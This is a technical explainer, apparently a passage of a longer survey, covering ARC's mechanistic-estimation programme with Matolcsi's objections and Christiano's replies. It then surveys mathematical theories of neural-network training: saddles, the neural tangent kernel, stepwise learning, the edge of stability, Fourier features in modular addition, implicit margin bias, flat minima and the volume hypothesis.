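ARC had also hoped for a stronger version of the matching sampling principle. It conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always keeps its total squared error over all budgets finite. A sampler's total is infinite, because its squared error is proportional to 1/N and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit, so a finite total amounts to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports estimators that achieve this for several problems, including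 estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. However, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. It does not refute the original principle, which only requires a mechanistic estimator to do as well as sampling.

### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's replies

David Matolcsi worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) until January 2025 and then wrote a series of posts about the obstacles to its plans. ARC announced the posts on its blog. Matolcsi recalled that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious version of the programme a 10 to 20% chance of success, while he put it at about zero.

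One reason to doubt the no-coincidence principle is the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns certain tables of 1s and −1s. Mathematicians have simple heuristic arguments for many famous conjectures, but Matolcsi reported that ARC had found none for this one. An algorithm that searches for explanations would also need a formal language for such arguments, and nobody has one.

Matolcsi worries most about *empirical regularities*, facts that a network has learned from data and that nothing inside the network explains. For example, GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because "Obama" followed "Barack" in its training text. An explanation of GPT-2's loss has to assume this fact without explaining it. But if an explanation could assume any fact this way, it could also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, which would make the explanation worthless.

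A related problem is where the search for explanations should stop. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. An algorithm rewarded for finding deeper explanations might waste compute rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model didn't use to make its predictions. Matolcsi saw no way to direct the search towards what matters. Tools add another difficulty, because a model's success may depend on things outside its weights, such as a Python interpreter or web pages.

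Paul Christiano, who shaped much of ARC's agenda, replied in 2026 that the plan had become more definite. ARC now aims to explain everything about purely computational systems and to accept brute facts only about data from an unknown source. For example, ARC should be able to deduce how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, and more accurately than by playing out games. The explanation no longer needs to include unimportant details, because the estimator can work them out case by case with its computing budget. In theory, this largely removes the problem of directing the search.

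Christiano proposes preferring simple facts about the world. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very little to state, whereas the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. Facts about tools would be learned from data in the same way. Winer adds that sampling the data is safe because nobody has optimised nature to look good when examined.

The induction circuit shows why this division makes sense. Its matching and copying can be deduced from the weights, but how much it lowers the loss depends on how often text repeats itself, which someone has to measure. Christiano acknowledges that ARC still has to decide which facts about the data to model, and that this is not its current focus. Another ARC researcher had already conceded to Matolcsi that the question is unavoidable in any realistic application.

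Christiano's replies make the programme easier to test, but they do not yet add evidence that it works. He expects that if it fails, it will probably also fail on well-defined computational tasks, where the failure could not be blamed on facts about the world. The 432-weight network in AlgZoo is trained on such a task.

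## Mathematical theories of how gradient descent reaches low loss

Proofs and mechanistic estimates start from weights that training has already found. Other mathematical work studies why gradient descent finds low-loss weights, and whether anyone could have predicted a circuit such as the Fourier algorithm from the task alone.

### Why descent seldom gets stuck

A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so its slope is zero only at the bottom. A neural network's loss is not convex, and its slope can also be zero elsewhere. At a local minimum, every small change to the weights raises the loss, and gradient descent stops. At a saddle, some small changes raise the loss and others lower it. Gradient descent slows down near a saddle but usually escapes.

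Bad local minima may be rare in networks with millions of weights, because the loss at a minimum has to curve upwards in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, only about one zero-slope point in a million would be a minimum with 20 directions, and networks have far more directions than that. This is only an intuition, because real curvatures are not independent. Baldi and Hornik proved a related result in 1989 for two-layer linear networks, which have no nonlinear step. Under mild conditions, every point where the slope is zero either is a saddle or has the lowest possible loss. Kawaguchi extended the proof to deeper linear networks in 2016. ReLU networks have no such general guarantee. For example, if every neuron in a layer outputs zero on every training example, those neurons get no gradient and cannot recover.

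Having at least as many weights as training examples also helps. Let r be the list of a network's errors, each the output minus the target, and let the loss be half the sum of their squares. The chain rule then gives

‖∇L‖² = rᵀ·K·r

Each entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the gradients of the outputs on examples i and j. It measures how much a step that changes one output also changes the other. ‖∇L‖² is at least 2·λ_min·L, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K, so if λ_min is positive, the gradient is zero only when the loss is zero.

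### Wide networks and the neural tangent kernel

When the steps are small, the errors change at the rate −K·r. The eigenvectors of K are patterns of error across the examples that K only stretches, each by its own eigenvalue λ. If K stayed constant during training, each pattern would shrink exponentially:

size at time t = starting size × e^(−λt)

Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

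For example, suppose two training examples have K = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. Equal errors on the two examples have eigenvalue 3, and equal and opposite errors have eigenvalue 1. Errors of 2 and 0 are the sum of a shared part (1, 1) and an opposite part (1, −1). After one unit of time, the shared part has shrunk to 5% and the opposite part to 37%, which leaves errors of 0.42 and −0.32. After five units, both errors are below 0.01 in magnitude.

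K normally changes as the weights change, but Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that it stays almost fixed in very wide networks, and named it the *neural tangent kernel*. It stays almost fixed because many tiny weight changes can together change the output enough to fit the data. Suppose the output is the sum of 10,000 neurons' contributions divided by 100, the square root of their number, and the weights have a size of about 1. If every output weight moves by 0.01 in a helpful direction, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 / 100 = 1. That can correct a typical error, yet no weight has moved by more than about 1%, so the gradients that make up K have hardly changed.

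The exponential formula therefore requires a very wide network, starting weights of the standard size, small steps and squared error. λ_min must also be positive, which it isn't if, for example, two identical inputs have different labels. When these conditions hold, the training loss goes to zero.

The argument works for any labels, so it fits the finding that image classifiers can memorise random ones. It may also explain why memorising them took somewhat longer than fitting the true labels. Similar images have similar gradients, so the errors they share lie along directions with large eigenvalues and shrink fast. Random labels put more of the error into differences between similar images, where the eigenvalues are small and the error shrinks slowly.

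### Why lazy training learns no features

In this regime, which Chizat and colleagues called *lazy*, the activations inside the network stay close to their random starting values. The network reaches low loss by combining features already present before training. Such a network could not develop the few sharp frequencies that appear in the weights of trained modular addition networks.

The same network enters a *rich* regime if the sum of 10,000 contributions is divided by 10,000 instead of 100. Every weight then has to move by about 1 to change the output by 1, so the weights and the features both change a great deal. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three. With a small output multiplier, the neurons grew and turned towards the three directions that the smaller network uses. With a multiplier 300 times as large,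 the loss fell but the neurons barely moved.

The lazy regime is easy to analyse but unrealistic for most training. Theories based on it often overestimate how many examples a network needs, because real networks can learn features that suit the task. There is some evidence that fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished language model a little further, comes close to the lazy regime.

### A plateau and a drop from a small start

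The smallest model of rich learning has two weights, a and b, and the loss

L = ½(1 − ab)²

Gradient descent with very small steps changes a at the rate (1 − ab)·b and b at the rate (1 − ab)·a. If both start at a small value ε, each grows in proportion to its own size, so growth is exponential but starts from almost nothing. The product u = ab follows

u(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/ε² − 1)·e^(−2t))

The loss starts close to 0.5, stays there for a while and then drops quickly:

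| Starting size ε | Time until loss reaches 0.45 | Time until loss reaches 0.05 | Length of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 2.68 | 1.84 |
| 0.01 | 3.15 | 4.99 | 1.84 |
| 0.001 | 5.45 | 7.29 | 1.84 |

Each tenfold reduction in the starting size ε adds ln 10 ≈ 2.30 to the wait, or 230 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and leaves the drop unchanged. The wait therefore grows as ln(1/ε).

The plateau is a saddle at a = b = 0. Training would stay there forever if it began exactly there, and it would converge to the saddle if it began with b exactly equal to −a. A random start almost never meets either condition, but training that starts close to meeting one spends longer on the plateau.

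The toy model of the induction circuit has three factors instead of two. Near zero, each factor grows in proportion to the product of the other two, and the plateau's length grows as 1/ε, where ε is the factors' starting size. Starting at 0.01 instead of 0.1 makes the plateau about ten times as long, so circuits with more interdependent parts can have much longer plateaus.

The two-weight model also has a lazy regime. Here K is the single number a² + b². If a starts at 10 and b at 0, the loss falls exponentially from the first step. By the end, a has grown only to 10.0005 and b to 0.1, so K has changed only from 100 to 100.02. When both weights start at 0.01 instead, K grows 10,000-fold, from 0.0002 to 2.

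### Stronger patterns first

A deep linear network multiplies its input by a matrix, but its training is nonlinear because that matrix is a product of several layers' weights. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues solved the training dynamics exactly for the case when the input components are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the initial weights are specially aligned. The relation between inputs and targets splits into separate patterns, each with a strength s (a singular value of the input-target correlation matrix). Each pattern follows the two-weight model with the loss ½(s − ab)².

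With a starting value of 0.01, a pattern with strength 4 is half learned at time 1.3, one with strength 1 at 4.6, and one with strength 0.25 at 15.6. If a network is learning the properties of living things, and many properties separate animals from plants but only a few separate birds from fish, it will learn to tell animals from plants first and may plateau for a long time before it separates birds from fish.

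According to Simon and colleagues, smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier batches and weight decay strengthen this tendency. The tendency also affects which of many zero-loss solutions training reaches.

Some related results cover nonlinear networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, studied how a deep ReLU network leaves the saddle at zero. Along the best escape direction, one pattern dominates the deeper layers. In layer ℓ, it is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other, which means at least twice as strong in layer 16. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, found that a two-layer network's first layer changes mostly along a small fixed set of directions, twice as many as the network has outputs. Their proof keeps the second layer fixed, but their experiments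 show the same effect in deeper networks.

### From saddle to saddle

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) attributes both the several plateaus a network stops at as its loss falls and the simpler solutions at earlier plateaus to how small networks are embedded in large ones. The theory covers any layer that adds up the contributions of similar units, such as neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads.

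If a network with one unit has reached the lowest loss it can, adding a second unit whose weights are all zero leaves the output unchanged. In many architectures the new unit also gets no gradient, because the gradient of its incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, and vice versa. The larger network is therefore at a point where the gradient is zero. This point is usually a saddle, because a small change to the new unit's weights can lower the loss further.

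Gradient descent also preserves certain relationships between units. Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients and stay equal, so a wide network can behave like a narrower one for a long time. During a plateau, the network leaves a saddle along a path that gives it one more effective unit. As the loss next drops, the network approaches the best solution available with that number of units. Zhang, Saxe and Latham trained six small architectures on tasks that needed two units, and each paused at a solution that a single unit could express.

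They found two reasons why units join one at a time. In linear networks, the cause is the data, because stronger patterns grow faster in all units at once. In networks whose output depends on the square of a unit's incoming weights, such as simplified attention, the cause is small differences in the random start. A unit of size v in these networks grows roughly at the rate v². If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second is only 0.083 when the first reaches 1, so a 10% gap has become twelvefold. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the second would have reached 0.9.

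Simulations confirmed predictions that follow from this difference. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus in simplified attention, because the largest random initial values are closer together when there are more heads. Adding neurons to a linear network had little effect on its plateaus. Making all the patterns in the data equally strong removed every plateau but the first in the linear network, while the attention model kept its plateaus.

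Training that starts from large random weights generally does not come near these saddles, and networks with the tanh activation probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. The results about saddles hold for deep networks, but the analysis of how training moves between them covers only two-layer networks.

### Alternating gradient flows

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn stepwise learning into an algorithm that predicts the order, timing and size of the drops. It divides the neurons of a two-layer network into dormant ones, which are still tiny, and active ones. It then alternates between two steps:

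1. Each dormant neuron separately turns towards the direction in which its output best matches the remaining error. The better the match, the faster it grows. The first to reach a threshold size becomes active.
2. The active neurons jointly adjust until they cannot lower the loss further. This leaves a new remaining error for the dormant neurons to match.

The researchers proved that, for one simple type of linear network, this procedure matches gradient descent with very small steps as the starting weights approach zero, but there is still no general proof.

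They also applied the theory to modular addition with modulus 20. They encoded the numbers as shifted copies of a signal made of three waves with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, rather than giving each number its own input. The theory predicts that the network learns the waves in that order, with the loss falling from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and then to 0. Numerical simulations of the algorithm closely followed the training.

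The order in which the network learns frequencies depends on that choice of signal. When every number has its own input, as is usual, all frequencies are equally strong, so only the random initialization can determine which the network learns first.

### The edge of stability

Most of these theories replace gradient descent with a smooth flow, as if the steps were infinitely small, but real steps can overshoot. In a valley with curvature s, each step multiplies the displacement from the bottom by 1 − ηs, where η is the learning rate, so the jumps grow if s exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.2, this limit is 10. A curvature of 8 gives a factor of −0.6, so the weights jump from side to side and settle, while a curvature of 11 gives −1.2, so each jump is larger than the last.

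Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when networks train on the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there while the loss continues to fall over longer periods. They called this the *edge of stability*.

The two-weight model shows how training can recover from overshooting. Its lowest losses lie in a valley along the curve ab = 1, where the curvature of the loss is a² + b². Each step multiplies the imbalance a² − b² by 1 − η²(1 − ab)², so overshooting brings the weights closer in size and moves them to a flatter part of the valley. From a = 3.3 and b = 0.32, with η = 0.2, the curvature is about 11. The jumps grow for 17 steps, and the loss rises from 0.002 to 0.27. By then the weights have moved far enough for the jumps to shrink, and they settle where the curvature is about 8.9.

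In a real network, the curvature keeps rising again after it falls, so it stays close to the limit. Researchers can explain why it stops rising better than why it rises. Simon and colleagues report that, for several optimisers, a smooth flow with an added penalty on curvature models full-dataset training well from start to finish. This makes the smooth theories a reasonable starting point, but researchers have not fully extended the result to training on small random batches.

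### Deriving Fourier features from training

Researchers can test these theories on modular addition because the circuit that networks learn for it is known. Reverse engineering found that trained networks represent the numbers as sine and cosine waves, and a theory of training should explain why.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) divides training into three stages. In the first, called lazy learning, the output layer fits the training data using random features. In the second, the remaining error gives the hidden neurons a useful signal, and each neuron learns a feature independently. In the third, the neurons interact, and the signal directs them towards features the network has not yet learned.

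In the independent stage, training adjusts each neuron's weights to increase what Tian calls an energy function. This function depends on the neuron's total activity over all pairs with the same answer. The energy is half the sum of the squared differences between each answer's total and the average total across answers. It is zero for a neuron whose activity is unrelated to the answer.

A short calculation shows why waves have high energy. If a neuron receives cos(wa) + cos(wb) and squares it, its average activity over all pairs with the sum c is 1 + cos(wc), which depends on the answer. If the neuron instead divides its squared weights equally between two frequencies, the part that depends on c becomes ½cos(w₁c) + ½cos(w₂c), and the energy is half as large. Tian proves that for an odd modulus, every local maximum of the energy has a single frequency. These maxima are all equally high, so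 a neuron's initial weights determine which one it reaches.

He and colleagues instead track the frequencies within each neuron. In their network with 512 neurons and modulus 23, every neuron ended up with a single frequency, and all 11 possible frequencies appeared. Their proof that the strongest and best-aligned frequency comes to dominate a neuron relies on the same rich-get-richer effect that separates attention heads in the saddle-to-saddle theory.

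Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, object that this analysis assumes from the start that waves matter for modular addition, because it begins by writing the weights as waves. They start from the training data instead. Their *probability signatures* are conditional probabilities, such as the chance that the second number is y and the answer is z when the first number is x. These probabilities determine the main terms of the gradient while the weights are small.

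For modular addition, the table of these probabilities for a given x has equal entries wherever z = y + x, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list of numbers by this table shifts the list by x places around the circle, apart from a constant factor. A shifted wave is still a wave of the same frequency, so the waves are eigenvectors of all these tables at once. When the gradient equations are rewritten in terms of these waves, each frequency evolves separately. This derivation doesn't require knowing about the Fourier circuit beforehand.

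In the same equations, weight decay filters out frequencies that start too weak. If a neuron's three sets of weights have the same strength m at some frequency, and their phases align, m changes at the rate C·m² − λ·m, where C depends on the data and λ is the weight decay. So m grows if it starts above λ/C and otherwise shrinks to zero. In an experiment with 10% random labels, the network without weight decay memorised all the training data and got none of the test pairs right. With λ = 0.0005 it generalised and did not fit the wrong labels, and with λ = 0.001 it failed to learn.

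All four derivations concern two-layer networks, and their main proofs rely on simplifications:

| Derivation | Loss | Activation | Data and starting conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunin and colleagues | squared error | squaring | all pairs; very small start; neurons of one frequency activate together |
| Tian | squared error | squaring | all pairs; hidden weights held at a fixed length |
| He and colleagues | cross-entropy | squaring, with an extension to ReLU | all pairs; small weights |
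| Wang and colleagues | cross-entropy | smooth near zero, with a squared term | all pairs, with error estimates for missing pairs and wrong labels; small start |

The objection to He and colleagues does not make their result wrong. Any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves, and it takes a proof to show that one wave dominates. But no one could use their method to find out what to look for in a task whose circuit is unknown. Tian's energy function, like Wang and colleagues' method, does not include waves, so in both cases the features come out of the data. Wang and colleagues also apply their method to another operation, XOR, where they report finding the frequency that the theory predicted.

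None of these derivations covers the transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered, which has an attention layer and a trainable embedding. The derivations make it plausible that random initialization largely determined which five frequencies the transformer learned, but they do not explain why it learned five.

### Word vectors from co-occurrence counts

Text has no exact rule like addition, but simple statistics of text are enough to derive some features. Word2vec is an older method that gives each word a vector, trained so that words that often occur near each other have vectors with a large inner product. In *Solvable dynamics of self-supervised word embeddings and the emergence of analogical reasoning* (2025), Karkada and colleagues replaced its loss with an approximation that holds for small vectors. With suitable weighting of the word pairs, training then tries to make the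 inner product for words i and j equal to

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Pᵢⱼ is the probability that the two words occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. The target is 0 for unrelated words, 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance, and −1 for words that occur together a third as often as chance.

Suppose the words "guitar", "piano", "goal" and "referee" each occur near themselves three times as often as expected by chance, near the other word on their topic twice as often, and near words on the other topic half as often. The entries of M are then 1, ⅔ and −⅔. The top eigenvector of M has an eigenvalue of 3 and gives the music words one sign and the football words the other. The other three eigenvalues are all ⅓. If the word vectors start small, training therefore separates the two topics first, and everything else takes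 roughly nine times as long to learn.

In the full solution, the vectors also acquire one pattern at a time, from the strongest to the weakest, until they run out of dimensions. On Wikipedia, the strongest patterns corresponded to recognisable topics, and the approximate model behaved much like word2vec. Kunin and colleagues count this among the known cases of stepwise learning.

Theories can rarely predict meaningful features from text before training begins. This one can because the model uses only pairs of words. A language model also uses word order and long passages, which a table of word pairs doesn't contain.

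### Theory, interpretability and real language models

In their April 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues argue that researchers in training theory and mechanistic interpretability need each other's work. Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions, that a circuit occupies a small part of the network, and that few features matter for any one input. A theory of training could predict when these assumptions hold and when they fail. It could also explain how a mechanism develops, much as evolution explains the anatomy that biologists describe. Interpretability gives theorists specific findings to explain. For example, theorists derived Fourier features because researchers had already found them in trained networks.

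Some of the theory already helps people train large models. The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, and searching for it on a large model takes a lot of compute. The scaling rules that keep wide networks in the rich regime also keep the best learning rate nearly constant as width changes. Developers can therefore find it on a small model and reuse it on a large one without knowing either model's circuits.

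These theories are still far from a full account of a language model. Deep linear networks capture nonlinear training but can only learn linear functions, while lazy networks can learn nonlinear functions without learning new features. Solvable models that combine nonlinear training with nonlinear functions exist only for special cases. A language model's loss also mostly declines smoothly, without visible steps. Kunin and colleagues suggest that this decline may contain many small transitions, as Michaud and colleagues proposed, but that would not identify the skills learned in those transitions.

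Simon and colleagues expect that extending theory to language models will take considerable time. No theory can yet reliably predict how quickly a realistic model's loss will fall as the model grows. Developers also train language models with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight. Theorists do not yet know why these consistently outperform plain gradient descent.

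## Why training picks one low-loss solution over another

A network with more weights than training examples usually has infinitely many settings that fit the data, and many of them fail on new data. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) studied LeNet, a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights. LeNet can fit its training images perfectly and still misclassify 10,000 test images. Ordinary training almost never produces such weights, and researchers disagree about why.

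One explanation is that gradient descent has an implicit bias towards solutions that generalise. A rival explanation, the *volume hypothesis*, is that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise take up far more space than those that don't, so almost any search would end at a solution that generalises.

### Gradient descent and the maximum margin

Implicit bias is clearest in a classifier without hidden layers, whose score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It outputs "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. Suppose the training data consists of two points, (2, 0) labeled "yes" and (0, −1) labeled "no". Any positive w₁ and w₂ classify both points correctly.

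The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is ln(1 + e^(−m)) for an example with margin m. The margins here are 2w₁ and w₂. Larger weights always lower the loss, so no finite weights minimize it, and the weights can keep growing for as long as training continues. Only the ratio of w₁ to w₂ affects the answers.

The boundary between "yes" and "no" is a line through the origin. Dividing each margin by the length of the weight vector gives that point's distance from the line. The distance of the closer point is largest when w₂ = 2w₁, where both points are 0.894 away. This is the maximum-margin solution. The table follows gradient descent from zero weights with very small steps, using the total loss on both points:

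| Time | w₁ | w₂ | w₂/w₁ | Loss | Distance of closer point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.561 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 2.18 | 1.20 | 0.13 | 0.769 |
| 1,000 | 4.15 | 6.90 | 1.66 | 0.0013 | 0.857 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.60 | 13.82 | 1.82 | 0.0000013 | 0.876 |

At first w₁ grows twice as fast as w₂, because the first point has the larger coordinate. But an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−m) as its margin m grows. The second point has the smaller margin, so it soon contributes more, and w₂ overtakes w₁. In the limit both margins grow at the same rate, which requires w₂ = 2w₁.

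Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the boundary with the largest margin, even though the loss has no term for distance from the boundary. This holds for every dataset that a linear classifier can separate, from any starting point, provided the steps are small enough. They also showed that convergence is very slow. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the gap to the largest margin closes only in proportion to 1/log t. Between times 1,000 and 1,000,000 in the table, the loss falls a thousandfold and the distance rises by only 0.019.

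This slow improvement may explain why further training can help after a classifier gets every training example right. The loss on held-out data can rise meanwhile, because growing weights increase the probability that the classifier assigns to its remaining wrong predictions.

The review *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains how the theorem relates to generalisation. Standard bounds guarantee low test error for a linear classifier with a large margin. They depend on the size of the margin relative to the inputs, so they can hold even when there are many more weights than examples.

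Which solution training picks depends on the loss function. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018) extended the result to linear networks of any depth, but found that it fails for losses that decline too slowly as the margin grows. With squared error, there is a finite solution, and if several weight settings fit the data, gradient descent on a linear model with weights initialized at zero converges to the one with the smallest weights.

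### Different optimisers favour different margins

Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. A simplified version moves every weight by the same amount. In the two-point example, that version would keep w₁ = w₂ and leave the closer point 0.707 from the boundary, compared with 0.894 for gradient descent.

The simplified version maximises a different quantity, the smallest margin relative to the largest single weight, known as the ℓ∞ margin. By that measure, its solution ties with that of gradient descent, since both have a smallest margin of 1 when the largest weight is 1. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a version of Adam tends to maximise the ℓ∞ margin in a class of smooth nonlinear networks if the learning rate decays. Muon, a newer optimiser, favours a margin that depends on the largest factor by which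 each weight matrix can stretch its input. *Watch Your Step* (2026) finds that which solution Adam tends towards also depends on how the learning rate changes during training.

The choice of optimiser can determine whether a network generalises. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues constructed a separable two-class problem on which gradient descent makes no test errors, while Adam's test error can come arbitrarily close to one half. They designed the problem to produce this contrast, so it doesn't show how often the choice of optimiser has this effect. They also found that adaptive methods often generalised worse on several practical networks of the time.

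### Margins in deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to many nonlinear networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive number c multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without offsets have this property, with L equal to the number of layers. In a three-layer network of this kind, doubling every weight multiplies each margin by eight without changing any of the network's answers.

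Lyu and Li divide the smallest margin by ‖θ‖^L to get a *normalised margin*, which doesn't change when the weights are scaled. They prove that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network gets every training example right, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. The direction of the weights approaches points that meet the first-order conditions for the largest margin. This is weaker than the linear result, because a point can meet those conditions without having the largest margin. For ReLU networks, the proof also assumes infinitely small steps.

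In an experiment on handwritten digits, the normalised margin kept rising after the network had fitted the data, but it reached only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. When Lyu and Li increased the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below 10^(−800). The networks also became harder to fool with small changes to the images.

The theorem does not apply directly to language models. It requires weights that get every training example right, but in a large body of text the same words can be followed by different tokens, so no model can always give the actual next token the highest score.

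### Fourier features from margin maximisation

Modular addition does have a right answer for every input, and the maximum margin is enough to identify the features in that case. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that the weights that give a simplified one-hidden-layer network the largest margin for their size encode Fourier features, like those that Nanda and colleagues had found by reverse engineering. The same method predicts the representation matrices that other networks use to combine rearrangements of objects.

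In the modulus-7 example, going from one frequency to three raised the margin from 0.38 to 3.50. Even if the network splits a fixed total strength among the three, the margin is 3.50/3 = 1.17, about three times as large as with a single frequency.

The derivation is simpler than the dynamical theories because it does not need to follow training step by step, but it has to assume that training ends at a maximum-margin solution. It also uses a measure of weight size suited to this network's architecture, whereas Lyu and Li's theorem uses ordinary length, so the derivation's result does not follow from theirs. Because the maximum-margin network uses every frequency, the theory does not explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer ended up using only five.

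### Low rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. Suppose a network has to learn a 2×2 matrix, and the training data includes three of its entries: 1 and 2 in the top row, and 2 at the bottom left. Any number in the remaining cell gives zero training loss, but only 4 gives the matrix a rank of 1, because it makes the second row a multiple of the first.

A network that represents the table as a product of weight matrices tends to reach the low-rank solution if its weights start very small. The strongest pattern grows first, as in the theories of stepwise training. If that pattern alone fits the data, no error remains to drive the growth of others. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) cites several proofs that gradient descent in linear networks leads to low-rank approximations. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported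 in 2023 that large steps in stochastic gradient descent also produce low-rank features in nonlinear networks.

A preference for low rank helps only when the true matrix has few independent patterns. If the missing entry were really 0, the network would predict the same value and be wrong.

### Flat minima

A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. A flat solution needs less precise weights, so in principle it has a shorter description, which is one reason to expect it to generalise. Gradient descent can also favour flat solutions because it overshoots where the curvature is too high. The University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* describes research in which this instability drives training towards flatter regions.

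The standard objection, which Dinh and colleagues raised in 2017, is that rescaling can change flatness without changing what the network computes. In the two-weight model, the curvature is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10 and b = 0.1. Both settings give the same product, so they must generalise equally well. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 has a similar effect.

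Flatness alone therefore cannot be what makes a network generalise. It could still help predict which of the solutions reached by training will generalise, because gradient descent treats rescaled versions of a network differently. Even then, whether flat networks generalise can depend on small details of the architecture. When the answer is the XOR of two of the inputs, every flattest two-layer ReLU network without offsets provably generalises, but with offsets in the first layer, a network can be equally flat and wrong on every unseen input.

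### Random networks favour simple functions

The volume hypothesis bases its explanation on the architecture rather than the optimiser. Different weight settings often compute the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

Suppose a single neuron has ten inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive. If each random weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, all ten are negative with probability 1/1,024, and the neuron then outputs 0 for every input. There are 2^1,024 ways to assign an output to each of the 1,024 possible inputs, so choosing one of these at random would give the all-zero function with probability 1 in 2^1,024.

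*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), by Mingard and colleagues, studies this bias in larger networks. The probability that random weights produce a given function falls roughly exponentially as the function becomes more complex. The bias depends on the size of the random weights. In some networks, large weights amplify small differences between inputs at each layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. At the extreme of this chaotic regime, every function is equally likely, and networks generalise worse as they approach that extreme.

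Such a bias can produce generalisation without any optimiser. Suppose that random weights compute the correct function with probability 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A function with an error rate of 10% gets 200 independent training examples right with probability 0.9^200, or about 7 × 10^(−10). So even if almost all random networks are at least that bad, the ones that fit all 200 examples are together more than a thousand times rarer than the correct networks. Someone who draws random weights until they fit the examples will therefore almost always get a network with less than 10% error. This result depends on the probability of the correct function, not on the number of weights.

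Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a result of this kind in *Deep lifts* for deep ReLU networks with real-valued weights. Consider a network drawn at random from all those of width W and depth D that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can compute the true function, the larger network's error rate is at most about wdWD/n, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. For a 100-wide, ten-layer network and a 4-wide, two-layer true function, wdWD is 8,000, well below the larger network's roughly 100,000 weights.

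The bound is this low because a small network fits inside a larger one in a huge number of ways. The small network's weights have to stay close to particular values, but many of the larger network's other weights can vary freely. Madhow and Wang also proved a weaker bound for when some training labels are wrong, although the random network has to fit those labels too. The constants make the guarantee loose in practice, and nobody could sample such a network directly, but the proof shows that an optimiser biased towards simplicity is not always necessary.

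### Guess and check

Chiang and colleagues tested the volume hypothesis with a method called *guess and check*. They drew every weight of LeNet at random between −1 and 1, kept the network if it classified all its training images correctly, and otherwise tried again. Each network had to distinguish two classes of MNIST digits or CIFAR10 images, with 2 to 32 training images.

The sets had to be this small because a random network's chance of fitting every image falls exponentially as images are added. If random networks had a 50% chance of classifying each image correctly, one in 65,536 would fit 16 images and one in 4.3 billion would fit 32. With ten classes and a 10% chance per image, the chance of fitting 600 images would be 10^(−600).

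The random networks that passed did much better than linear classifiers, and about as well as networks trained with stochastic gradient descent. But this comparison covers only networks with similar loss, after correcting for the size of their weights. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent would do much better without this restriction, because most of the random networks have higher losses. For larger training sets, they used other gradient-free searches, and the networks these found also generalised about as well. These searches improve a starting network step by step, so they are weaker evidence about volume.

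Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the similarity to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 networks by each method to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart from 16 training images:

| Method | Starting weights | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent | between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
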